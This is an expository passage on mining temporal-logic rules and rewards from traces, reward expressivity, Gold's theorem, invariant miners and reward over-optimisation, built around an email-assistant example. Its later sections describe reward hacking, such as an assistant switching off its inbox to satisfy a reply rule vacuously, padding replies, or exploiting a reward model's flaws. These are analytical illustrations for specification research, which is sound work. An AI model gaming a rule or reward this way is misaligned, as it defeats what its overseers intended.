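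Sometimes the demonstrator follows the rule but a faulty sensor records the trace incorrectly. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses this problem. Earlier methods for noisy data mostly allowed for wrong labels on whole traces but assumed the traces themselves were accurate.

They assume that each recording has at most k errors, where an error changes one predicate at one step from true to false or the reverse. The number of such changes between two traces is their Hamming distance. For each recorded trace, the program lists the group of all traces within distance k. A trace with four steps and three predicates has twelve values, so its group has 13 traces when k = 1 and 79 when k = 2. A formula fits a good recording if at least one trace in its group satisfies the formula, and a bad recording if at least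 one trace violates it. The program searches for a small formula that fits as many recordings as possible, using a solver that minimises a numerical function of true-or-false variables.

Fahim and colleagues corrupted traces from known formulas and ran ten tests. They judge their results closer to the true formulas than an existing learner's, even when they gave that learner the same hints about which predicates the formula must mention. But none of their ten learned formulas matched the true one. The table shows some of the differences.

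| True rule | Learned rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| If the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step | If the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied (three of four tests) | The condition runs the other way, and the temperature is missing |
| G(p → G q) | G(p → q) | q no longer has to stay true |
| G ¬p | ¬p | p is forbidden only at the first step |
| F p | p | p must happen at the first step |

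A controller could satisfy the learned air-conditioning rule by never switching the system on. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they judged closeness by reading the formulas rather than using a numerical measure. The method also needs traces labelled good or bad and a known limit on the number of errors, which is more information than ordinary demonstrations provide.

### What the demonstrations cannot settle

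Most of these methods can tolerate some faulty demonstrations. The exception is the tool of Afzal and colleagues, which needs a formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues still gives a rule a score of 7.5 if six of ten demonstrations satisfy it and random behaviour satisfies it 10% of the time. But the method can favour the wrong rule when most demonstrations contain the same mistake. Suppose someone demonstrates the assistant's task ten times, edits the draft after approval each time, and asks for a second approval only once. Only one demonstration in ten then satisfies the intended rule (p = 0.1), while random behaviour satisfies it a third of the time, so the method gives it a probability of 0. The weaker rule "an approval happens" fits all ten runs and scores 6.9. A later section covers demonstrators who are systematically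 mistaken.

The scores also depend on knowing how the environment works. Suppose the email program disables the send button until the current draft has approval. Every run, even a random one, then obeys the intended rule, so q is 1 and the demonstrations give no evidence that anyone cares about approval. A learner whose model left out the disabled button would use q = 1/3 and wrongly treat obedience as a choice. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues need a model of the environment to calculate q, and Kasenberg and Scheutz need one to calculate the random agent's violation cost. Shah and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that every clause has an even chance of being true, so their method gives the same credit to a clause that the environment enforces as to one that the demonstrator worked to satisfy.

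Finally, the true rule has to be among the candidates. In one of Shah and colleagues' navigation tests, some destinations had a fixed order and others did not. The researchers left out the single-chain prior because it could not produce the true formula. They knew this because they had written the formula themselves, but someone with only demonstrations would not know which prior to leave out. Their templates can express "no sending until an approval", but with only the events e, a and s they cannot express that an edit cancels the approval, so the closest formula would accept "e a e s".

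A rule's posterior probability is relative to the other rules in the pool, so it can be high even when the correct rule is missing. If the pool for the assistant's three good traces held only the first three rules in the earlier table, "an approval happens" would get a probability of 76%, although it allows the assistant to change an approved draft and then send it.

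## What can a rule express that a reward cannot, and the reverse?

A reward learner can also fail because the reward function it needs is outside the set it searches. Many learners search only reward functions that score one step at a time, and no such function over the email assistant's events captures the approval rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes specifications as more expressive than reward functions. That is true of step-by-step rewards but not of rewards in general, because a yes-or-no rule is itself a reward function on whole traces.

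### Memory and reward machines

If each event carries a fixed reward, traces that contain the same events in any order earn the same total reward, unless the designer discounts later rewards. Discounting makes order matter, because an event counts for more the earlier it happens, but it doesn't solve the problem. Each row of the table compares two traces that differ only in the order of two neighbouring events.

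| Good trace | Bad trace | The good trace scores higher only if |
|---|---|---|
| e a s | e s a | an approval earns more than a sending |
| e e a s | e a e s | an edit earns more than an approval |
| e a s e | e a e s | a sending earns more than an edit |

No three numbers can meet all these conditions.

The extra bit of state described earlier, which records whether the current draft has approval, solves the problem. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, so whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the designer puts in the state.

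A reward machine supplies such memory in a standard form, as an automaton with a reward on each transition. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a function that updates the machine state after each step, and a function that gives the reward. An ordinary Markovian reward is a machine with one state. The assistant needs two:

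| Machine state | Edit | Approval | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| unapproved (start) | 0, stay | 0, go to approved | −1, stay |
| approved | 0, go to unapproved | 0, stay | 0, stay |

Now "e a s" totals 0 and "e s a" totals −1. Every trace that obeys the rule totals 0, and every other trace totals less.

An ordinary learning algorithm can use the machine by treating each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state. This makes the problem larger, since 1,000 environment states and 10 machine states give 10,000 pairs. The designer also has to know what the machine should remember, and a designer who knows that the relevant fact is "approved since the last edit" already knows most of the rule.

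### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a reward cannot express when the state is fixed. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of traces. For each, they proved that there are some tasks no Markovian reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

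A consistency requirement has the same structure. Suppose the assistant dates two letters, and the office accepts British or American dates as long as the letters match. Let B₁ and A₁ be the rewards for each format in the first letter, and B₂ and A₂ those in the second. The two matching policies earn B₁ + B₂ and A₁ + A₂, while the two mixed policies earn B₁ + A₂ and A₁ + B₂. The two pairs have the same total, so the matching policies can't both earn more than both mixed ones. A temporal formula can express the requirement directly as "always British or always American", and a reward machine can enforce it by recording the first format in its state.

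The proof assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards, and an agent that maximises its expected discounted total reward from the starting state. Some of the inexpressible tasks are trivial, such as preferring one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states, they found inexpressible sets under nearly all the conditions they tried. But random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people set, so this doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

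They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markovian reward for a given finite environment, or reports that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. The designer therefore needs to know where the agent will operate.

### Priorities, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of goal that people commonly have. They define a task as a complete ranking of policies because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. Their results depend on this definition, because if a task were just one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markovian reward would always make that policy optimal.

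The researchers first prove that, for an agent with several objectives, if a Markovian reward can express the desired ranking, then a weighted sum of the objectives can too. A Markovian reward therefore can't express strict priorities, except in degenerate cases. Suppose the office wants as few unapproved emails as possible, and uses the number of drafts sent only to break ties. Policy A sends an unapproved email in 1 run per 1,000 and gets half the drafts out. Policy B does so in 2 runs per 1,000 and gets 90% out. With 10 points for each draft sent and a penalty of 1,000 for each unapproved email, A averages 5 − 1 = 4 and B averages 9 − 2 = 7, so B earns the higher reward even though the office prefers A. A penalty of 10,000 would put A first, but the same problem would arise if violations were rarer.

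Attitudes to risk are also hard to express with a reward. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers an even chance of 11 points or nothing, averaging 5.5, to a certain 5. A cautious designer might want to score each run by the square root of its total, which makes the certain option better (2.24 against 1.66). Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can produce this scoring when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any two such rewards that rank all traces alike have totals that differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. The result depends on ranking all traces, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible, so a suitable reward may still exist for a known environment.

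Modal goals concern what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can penalise every state from which return is impossible. But those states differ between environments, so no ordinary reward function expresses the goal in all of them. LTL cannot express it either, because it describes only what happens in a trace. Branching-time logics describe the tree of possible futures and can express many modal goals.

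Specialised learning algorithms exist for some goals of each of the three kinds, including strict priorities. For example, an office could rank policies first by how often they satisfy the approval rule and then by a reward for speed.

### Turning temporal formulas into rewards

One way to train an agent to satisfy a formula is to convert the formula into a reward. The conversion preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The conversion must also work without the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

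Alur and colleagues prove that no conversion of "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay safe" into discounted rewards guarantees, in every environment, that maximising reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the rule. This holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history. The obstacle is discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. Reaching it for certain after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while an even chance of reaching it after one step is worth 0.495, so the agent chooses the even chance. A higher discount factor would fix this case, but the problem would return in an environment where the certain route takes longer.

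Using the long-run average reward per step avoids discounting, and Alur and colleagues show that it works for both formulas if the reward comes from a reward machine. Averages have a different weakness, which *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward doesn't depend on past visits, one visit followed by endless driving elsewhere has the same long-run average as never visiting. A reward machine that counts visits can give 1 point per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise. The assistant would need a similar counter for the rule "exactly one sending".

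Le and colleagues prove that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, provided the machine takes the environment's states and actions as input. Alur and colleagues had shown that a machine that takes only the formula's predicates as input cannot handle even "b happens infinitely often".

### What learners can guarantee

Even with the right objective, a learner may need unlimited experience. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that they exist for an LTL formula only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it.

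The argument uses two environments in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two buttons. Usually nothing happens, but with a small probability p, one button takes the agent permanently to the goal and the other takes it to a trap. The two environments differ only in which button does which, so an agent that has seen neither outcome can only guess which environment it is in. To choose correctly with probability 0.9 in both, it needs at least about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples fixed beforehand is enough.

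Discounted rewards avoid the problem by making the choice matter less. If success takes about a million steps, its discounted value is close to zero, so pressing the wrong button reduces the expected return very little. The better guarantee therefore comes partly from giving less weight to the distant future.

The approval rule is a safety property, so it has no PAC guarantee when runs can go on forever. If the office stops every run after 100 events, the verdict is always known by then, and a guarantee becomes possible. Knowing the environment's smallest transition probability also helps.

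Without such knowledge, learners can still reach an optimal policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that runs in stages, using 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on as its guess for the smallest transition probability. The paper proves that from some stage onwards every policy the algorithm produces is exactly optimal, but that stage depends on unknown features of the environment. The result covers goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states", and all LTL formulas can be reduced to goals of this form.

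*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents a method that is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy without estimating transition probabilities. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the method stores about 10,000 value estimates instead of up to 10 million transition estimates. It assumes that the agent cannot postpone finishing forever. Environments where the agent can do so, such as one where an assistant could edit a draft endlessly, need to be converted first.

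### What a yes-or-no rule leaves out

The approval rule treats a prompt, thorough email and a late, careless one alike, provided a person approved both. We can rank policies by how often they satisfy the rule, but it can't rank two traces that both satisfy it or both violate it. A trace with one unapproved email violates the rule just as a trace with five does, while the reward machine above gives them −1 and −5.

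A rule also can't express how much of one good thing makes up for less of another. Suppose the office would accept up to three hours' delay for each extra source the assistant checks. A reward can express this by adding 3 points per source and subtracting 1 per hour. A rule has to set fixed limits, such as "at most two hours late, with at least four sources checked". An email with four sources that is two hours late then passes, while one with ten sources that is a minute later fails. More rules with different limits would give a finer scale, but someone would still have to decide which combinations are better, and giving every combination a score produces a reward function.

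### Robustness as a partial remedy

Signal temporal logic (STL) goes some way towards solving this by measuring how far a trace is from breaking or satisfying a rule. This measure is called robustness, written ρ. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* defines it step by step:

- For a condition of the form μ ≥ 0, ρ is the value of μ.
- For "not p", ρ is the negative of p's robustness.
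- For "p and q", ρ is the smaller of the two robustness values.
- For "always p" within a time interval, ρ is the smallest value p takes there. For "eventually p", it is the largest.

A trace satisfies the rule if its robustness is positive and violates the rule if its robustness is negative. If a robot must stay within wifi range, for example, the robustness is the wifi range minus the robot's greatest distance from the router.

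Robustness can rank two traces that both satisfy a rule, but the ranking can be arbitrary when the margins have different units. Suppose a rule requires an email to go out before its deadline and after the approver has had the draft for at least two minutes. Email A goes out 3 hours before the deadline and gives the approver 0.5 minutes more than the minimum. Email B goes out 0.6 hours before the deadline and gives the approver 0.6 minutes more than the minimum. Robustness is the smaller number, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. If the office measures reading time in seconds instead, A scores 3 and B still scores 0.6, which reverses the ranking. Someone has to choose the scales, which again means setting an exchange rate between the two margins.

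Only the smallest margin counts, so improving any other has no effect. Weighted versions of STL let a designer give some parts of a formula more importance, and another version measures how much delay a trace could tolerate. None of this helps much with the approval rule, because an approval either happened or did not.

Robustness can also make learning easier. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, point out that in a complex environment an agent earns a yes-or-no reward too rarely to learn much from it. Their method takes intermediate goals from an automaton and uses robustness to signal when an action would lead to a safety violation. They used it to train a robot arm to reach goals in a cluttered, cabinet-like space.

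### Whole responses and missing predicates

Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markovian reward, citing the work of Christiano and colleagues on games and simulated robots as an example. But reward models for language models usually give one score to a whole response, so the limits on Markovian rewards do not apply to them directly. Such a model could score "e a s" above "e s a" if its input included the log, and it could reward matching dates. Whether it learns to do so depends on the comparisons in its training data.

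Even when developers score whole responses, training maximises an average, so enough good results can outweigh a rare violation, as they did for policy B. If developers score a long task one step at a time, the limits on Markovian rewards apply again.

Vocabulary is a bigger problem for rules, because a program can check a formula only if it has a test for each predicate in it. The log can show whether a person approved a draft, but there is no agreed test for whether a reply is helpful or tactful. A designer could use a language model as the test and then write G(request → F helpful), "every request eventually gets a helpful reply". The formula is precise, but almost everything the designer cares about then depends on which replies the model classifies as helpful. If the model learned to classify replies from human examples, it would be much like a reward model with a threshold applied to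 its score.

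## When does a mined rule fit only the traces it was mined from?

Even with an adequate vocabulary, a mined rule can be too strict, rejecting acceptable behaviour that nobody recorded, or too loose, accepting behaviour that nobody wants. "There are at most two edits" is too strict for the email assistant, because some drafts need a third edit. "An approval happens" is too loose, because it accepts "e a e s". The formula (F a) U s makes both mistakes, because it accepts the late approval "e s a" and rejects the abandoned draft "e a".

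A new good trace can show that a rule is too strict. But if a rule's only fault is that it is too loose, it accepts every good trace, so good traces can't reveal the problem.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a general result about learning from positive examples alone. He wrote about languages, treated as sets of sentences, but his argument applies equally to specifications, which are sets of traces. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the logic of the argument.

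Suppose a learner is given a collection of specifications, one of which is the target. It receives the target's acceptable traces one at a time, in any order, as long as every acceptable trace appears eventually. After each trace, it guesses a specification. The learner succeeds if all its guesses from some point onwards are the target, even if it can't detect when it has reached that point. The collection is learnable if a single learner succeeds for every target in it and every order of traces.

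Gold's theorem implies that a collection of specifications is not learnable if it contains an endless chain of ever looser specifications and the specification that accepts exactly the traces accepted by at least one of them. For the assistant, the chain could be "at most one edit", "at most two edits" and so on, and the specification that accepts all of these traces would be "any number of edits".

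To see why, try to fool a learner as follows. Show it traces with at most one edit until it guesses "at most one edit". Then include traces with two edits until it guesses "at most two edits", and continue in the same way. There are two possible outcomes:

- The learner gets stuck at some stage n and never settles on "at most n edits", perhaps because it has jumped to "any number of edits". Keep showing it traces with at most n edits. "At most n edits" is then the target, and the learner never identifies it.
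- The learner passes every stage. With a little care over the order, it eventually sees every trace with any number of edits. "Any number of edits" is then the target, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

Automata and LTL can both express all these rules, so no method can learn every automaton, or every LTL formula, from good traces alone. More memory or a cleverer algorithm doesn't help, because the argument applies to any way of turning traces into guesses.

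Johnson points out that the theorem is about collections of languages, though people often misread it as saying that some individual languages are too complex to learn. A learner that always guesses "at most two edits" is right whenever that is the target. Real miners have similar biases. Daikon's range template sets the limit at the largest number in the traces, while k-tails may allow any number. Each is right for some offices, but we can't tell from good traces which kind of office this is.

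### What extra assumptions buy

One remedy is to consider fewer candidates. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed which collections of specifications can be learned from good examples. Each specification needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its traces that no stricter specification in the collection fully accepts. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this condition prevents the learner from settling on a rule that is too loose. "Any number of edits" has no tell-tale here, because if n is the largest number of edits in a finite set of traces, "at most n edits" accepts them all.

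A finite collection always meets the condition. Texada's template gave only six candidates for the assistant, and a limit on formula size also leaves a finite number. If the target is among the candidates, a learner that keeps guessing a strictest candidate that fits every trace so far will eventually be right. Some infinite collections are also learnable, including the "pattern languages" that Angluin studied in 1979.

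A preference for simple formulas is not enough when the learner sees only good traces, because the simplest formula that fits them is always "true". The preference works much better when the learner also sees bad traces. Suppose the learner always guesses the first formula, in order of size, that fits all the labelled traces. Only finitely many formulas come before the intended one, and each wrong one disagrees with it on at least one trace. Once those traces have appeared with correct labels, the learner has a correct formula and keeps it. Gold used this strategy, which he called identification by enumeration, in several of his positive results.

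Richer traces can also replace bad examples. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, attach a colour to every step of each good example. The colour depends on the target and the steps so far. For the edit limits, the log could show green while another edit is allowed and red once the limit is reached. A trace that turns red after its second edit would immediately show that the limit is two.

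Charikar and colleagues prove that, with k kinds of event, k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable collection of candidates learnable from good examples. Two colours are enough if every candidate is an infinite set of traces that some automaton accepts. They compare the colours to comments in source code and to a language model's written reasoning. But their colours are chosen to distinguish the candidates, so anyone who could colour the assistant's log correctly would already know a lot about the rule. Ordinary comments may not distinguish the candidates.

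### How many runs are enough?

These results assume unlimited data and don't show how much a learner needs. If an acceptable behaviour, such as approving the same draft twice, occurs in a fraction f of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that it is absent from all N runs is (1 − f)ᴺ. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the probability of not seeing it in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

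| How often the behaviour occurs | Absent from 30 runs | Absent from 300 runs | Absent from 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 4% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% of runs | 74% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.1% of runs | 97% | 74% | 5% |

An acceptable behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of being missing from 300 runs. A real task has many unusual cases, and if 20 acceptable behaviours are each this rare, about one of them will be missing on average. A miner whose templates can describe that absence may then produce a rule that forbids the behaviour.

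The same calculation applies to bad traces and rules that are too loose. If 1% of the assistant's violations are late approvals such as "e s a", a sample of 300 violations has a 5% chance of containing none of them. The learner could then return G(e → F a), which allows late approvals.

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for software tests. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that adds a number to a counter. The tests called it many times, but only once for each counter. Daikon therefore inferred that the counter is always 0 when the procedure starts, and rerunning the same tests would not have corrected this, however many times they were run.

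### How often mined invariants are wrong

A specification usually combines many invariants with "and", so a false invariant makes it too strict and a missing one makes it too loose. Precision therefore roughly measures the first error and recall the second.

Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 classes for which programmers had already written some assertions. The classes came from sources such as standard libraries and students' code. Daikon inferred over 19,500 assertions, about a third of them incorrect or irrelevant, and found about 60% of those the programmers had written. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, report that 40–100% of the inferred assertions in the 2009 study were correct when the test suites were large, 90% on average. Both sets of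 figures can be right because a correct assertion can still be irrelevant.

Staats and colleagues got lower figures for three small Java classes, where between 65% and 83% of the invariants Daikon inferred were correct. They gave Daikon 1,000 random test inputs per class, then tried to refute the invariants with 100,000 more and by manual examination. They left out preconditions, which describe what must be true when a procedure starts, because a tester cannot know which ones the programmer intended.

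Hellendoorn and colleagues sampled 35 methods from seven C# projects and had two experienced programmers judge each of 499 conditions inferred by Daikon, including preconditions. The raters considered 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant to the method. They judged half the preconditions invalid, compared with 37% of the conditions on a method's result. We would expect this difference if preconditions mostly reflect the inputs that testers happened to choose. One precondition required every item in a list to be either "Name" or "ToString".

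Checking the rules on tests that the miner has not seen catches only some of these errors. Hellendoorn and colleagues ran random tenths of each test suite 100 times and marked a condition as invalid if it held in some runs but not in others. Among the hand-labelled conditions they could compare, nearly 30% of those that people had judged invalid still passed. *ClassInvGen* (2025) reports the same problem in C++ programs, because the held-out tests built data structures much like those in the original tests.

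### Which tests help

In *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017) studied this question with a 1,549-line banking program they had written. They ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests and compared its output with a specification written by hand. Unit tests check small pieces of the program, while integration tests check how the pieces work together.

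| Tests | Number | Instructions covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of invalid requests | 9 | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| All unit tests | 46 | 23% | 52% | 32% |
| All integration tests | 94 | 90% | 96% | 28% |
| All tests | 140 | 91% | 98% | 28% |

Covering more of the program greatly increased the number of correct invariants, but precision hardly changed because the number of incorrect ones also rose, from 517 with the smallest set of tests to 2,340 with the largest. The reported recall is too high, because the researchers added many of the correct invariants to the reference list after Daikon itself had produced them.

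The tests used fixed inputs, so executing more code did not necessarily try more values. Daikon reported that a deposit is always 50, 100 or 200, but never the intended rule that a deposit is at least 0. Chircop and colleagues recommend testing each behaviour many times with different inputs. For the assistant, this would mean varying the number of edits, the approver and the time left before the deadline, as well as making sure each button gets pressed.

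An incorrect rule can at least suggest a missing test. *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* points out that such a rule reflects either a gap in the tests or a feature of the program's environment. If Daikon reports that the number of hours before the deadline is never 0, a tester can test sending an email exactly at the deadline.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

A more recent approach has a language model read the source code and propose candidate invariants, then discards those that fail when the program runs. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) compare one such tool, Oca, with Daikon, which Ernst helped to create. They sampled 50 invariants from each tool across six large Java projects and rewrote Daikon's in Oca's notation so that reviewers could not easily tell which tool had produced which. Two reviewers judged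 whether each invariant followed from the code and the programmer's apparent intent. The reviewers agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third person decided the rest.

The reviewers rejected 38 of Daikon's 50 invariants (76%) and 9 of Oca's (18%). In a separate test on 25 real bugs, Oca's invariants exposed 9 and Daikon's 4. An invariant counted as exposing a bug if it held on the ordinary tests, failed on the tests that reveal the bug, and held throughout the corrected program.

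The sample is small and the judgements are subjective. The researchers had also used the same six projects to choose Oca's prompt, and three were too large for Daikon to process in full. Still, the difference is large. A language model that reads the assistant's code would probably infer that the approved version should match the current one, and would be unlikely to propose that the hours are never 0. This would supply the kind of extra assumption that Gold's theorem shows a learner needs.

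Evidence from failing runs also seems to help. *SemLoc* (2026) used invariants to locate bugs. Daikon, which learned only from passing tests, produced 78 invariants per program, and these ranked the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs. Language models given the failing tests as well produced 3.4 constraints per program and ranked the faulty line first in 32.2%. The models were also given the code, so the failing tests may explain only part of the difference.

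All these figures are for conditions on variables. A later section covers how well rules and automata mined from language-model agents fit new traces.

### What happens when an agent is trained against a reward model

An error that rarely matters in ordinary use can become common once an agent trains against the rule or reward. Researchers call this over-optimisation in reward models, where the score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off or falls.

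The coverage calculation helps explain this. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a flattering phrase that the reward model wrongly scores very highly. A training set of 300 comparisons contains 600 drafts, and there is a 55% chance that none of them has the phrase. If the assistant writes 16 drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, it has only a 1.6% chance of producing the phrase. If it writes 8,192 drafts, it will almost certainly produce the phrase and choose a draft that contains it.

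In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation by training reward models on the choices of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges, and then optimising against the trained models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the main result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The gold reward at first rises in proportion to √K, then peaks and declines, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original, a measure of how far optimisation has changed the policy's behaviour. For picking the best of N responses, K is usually estimated as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8 when N is 8,192.

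The 2022 work did not find a clear law for how the amount of training data affects this. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

In the theoretical model, the quality of each response is a random draw from a bell curve. The best of n draws is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect selection has diminishing returns. The comparisons also limit how many responses the learner has information about. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation doesn't help and may do harm.

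They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model (1 would be a perfect fit). Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but a linear function of M fitted badly, at 0.571. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and used a model in place of people, so the figures may differ in practice.

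According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new comparisons slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### What happens when an agent is trained against a rule

An agent can also exploit a rule that is too loose. For example, G(request → F reply) means "every request is eventually followed by a reply". The part in brackets is true whenever no request arrives, so a trace without requests satisfies the rule, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose an assistant that tries to answer everyone satisfies the rule in 98% of runs because it occasionally misses a message. If it can switch off the inbox, it can satisfy the rule in 100% of runs, so training will favour switching it off.

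The same formula leaves other gaps:

| What the assistant does | Why the rule still holds |
|---|---|
| It switches off the inbox | No request arrives |
| It collects ten requests and sends one reply at the end | The reply comes after all ten requests |
| It answers every request with "Received" | The log counts any outgoing message as a reply |

It would be better to take away the assistant's control of the inbox, or to forbid it to switch the inbox off, than to require at least one request. With that requirement, the assistant would fail on a day when no requests arrive.

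A miner can also produce vacuous rules directly. If nobody withdraws an approval in the traces, "after a withdrawal, the assistant never sends" and "after a withdrawal, the assistant eventually sends" both hold. Texada can hide such rules, but the specification then contains nothing about withdrawals.

Loose mined rules are especially risky when the agent has another goal. If the office rewards fast sending and requires only G(e → F a), the best strategy is to send immediately and ask for approval afterwards.

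Training against a rule that is too strict usually makes the agent less useful. An assistant limited to two edits would send unfinished drafts or give up on them. A rule that forbids sending when exactly 0 hours remain can have a stranger effect, because an assistant that finishes a draft at that moment has to wait until the email is late.

An advantage of a yes-or-no rule over a reward model is that an agent has nothing more to gain from the rule once every run satisfies it, whereas a reward model's score can often keep rising. But designers usually also want the agent to finish tasks, and rewarding it for that keeps pushing it towards whatever the rule allows. There is also much less evidence on mined rules than on reward models. It includes small cases, such as the FrozenLake controller that obeyed "never move up" and walked into a hole, rather than experiments that measure how the harm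 grows with optimisation.

### When reading the rule helps

When the formula is short and the vocabulary is small, people can look for gaps before training starts. For example, G(e → F a) accepts 21 of the 39 possible traces of one to three events using e, a and s. Someone who reads through those 21 will find "e s a" and can see that the rule allows late approvals.

Checking a rule against longer traces requires a program, because 20 kinds of event give about 10 trillion traces of length ten. The program can search for a trace that satisfies the rule but has some undesirable feature, such as sending something before any approval. It can also test for vacuous satisfaction by checking whether the rule can hold if no request ever arrives. These questions have definite answers when the set of events is finite. With a neural reward model, testers usually have to try examples and hope to find a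 bad one that scores well.

A person still has to think of the undesirable feature. Reading the rules also helps less when they are too strict, since "there is exactly one sending" looks sensible to someone who has forgotten that the office sometimes sends reminders. A later section describes how often people misjudge mined invariants.

The amount of output also matters. Daikon reported 312,607 invariants for one of the projects that Arvan and colleagues studied, too many for anyone to check, though each one is readable.

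Finally, some gaps come from the log or the labels rather than the formula. The program that writes the log might count an empty message as a reply. If "helpful" depends on a language model's classification, an agent can learn to exploit that model's errors, just as it would a reward model's. And if the log doesn't record switching off the inbox, a trace in which the assistant did so looks the same as one from a day when nobody wrote.

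## Do traces show what was intended, or only what was done?

More varied runs can correct a rule that rests on gaps in the data. They don't help when a system regularly does something its designers never wanted, such as the email assistant's "e a e s", in which it corrects an approved draft and sends it without asking again. The argument that a miner cannot learn the intended rule from such traces has four premises:

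1. The traces come from the assistant as it is, not from the assistant the office wanted.
2. A miner returns regularities, meaning patterns that hold in all or nearly all of the traces.
3. A habitual fault is a regularity.
4. New traces from the same assistant contain the fault about as often as the old ones.

More traces therefore don't help the miner separate the fault from the intention. A second office might use the same assistant but not mind corrections after approval. Both offices' traces would look the same, so a miner that receives only traces must infer the same rule for both, and that rule is wrong for at least one of them.

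### Counting on faults to be rare

The standard reply is that faults are usually rarer than correct behaviour, which is why Ammons and colleagues' miner deletes rare transitions. Engler, Chen and colleagues (*Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, 2001) used the same reasoning to find errors in Linux and OpenBSD without knowing the systems' rules beforehand, though their tools read source code instead of traces. If programmers follow one call with another in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably a bug.

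To rank possible rules, they count the n places where a rule applies and the k places where the code obeys it. They then calculate

z = (k/n − 0.9) / √(0.09/n),

which measures how far the rule's success rate lies above an expected 90%. A rule that holds in 999 of 1,000 cases scores 10.4, while one that holds in 3 of 4 scores −1. A person reads the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stops when too many are false alarms. In one search of Linux, for calls that must follow other calls, this method found 23 errors and gave 11 false alarms.

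Suppose the assistant edits a draft after approval 1,000 times. If it asks again before sending in 990 of those cases, the rule "ask again" scores 9.5, and the method correctly flags the ten omissions as likely bugs. But if it asks again in only ten cases, the rule "send without asking again" gets the same score, and the method flags the ten correct runs instead. More data in the same proportions only raises the wrong rule's score, which reaches 30 with 10,000 cases.

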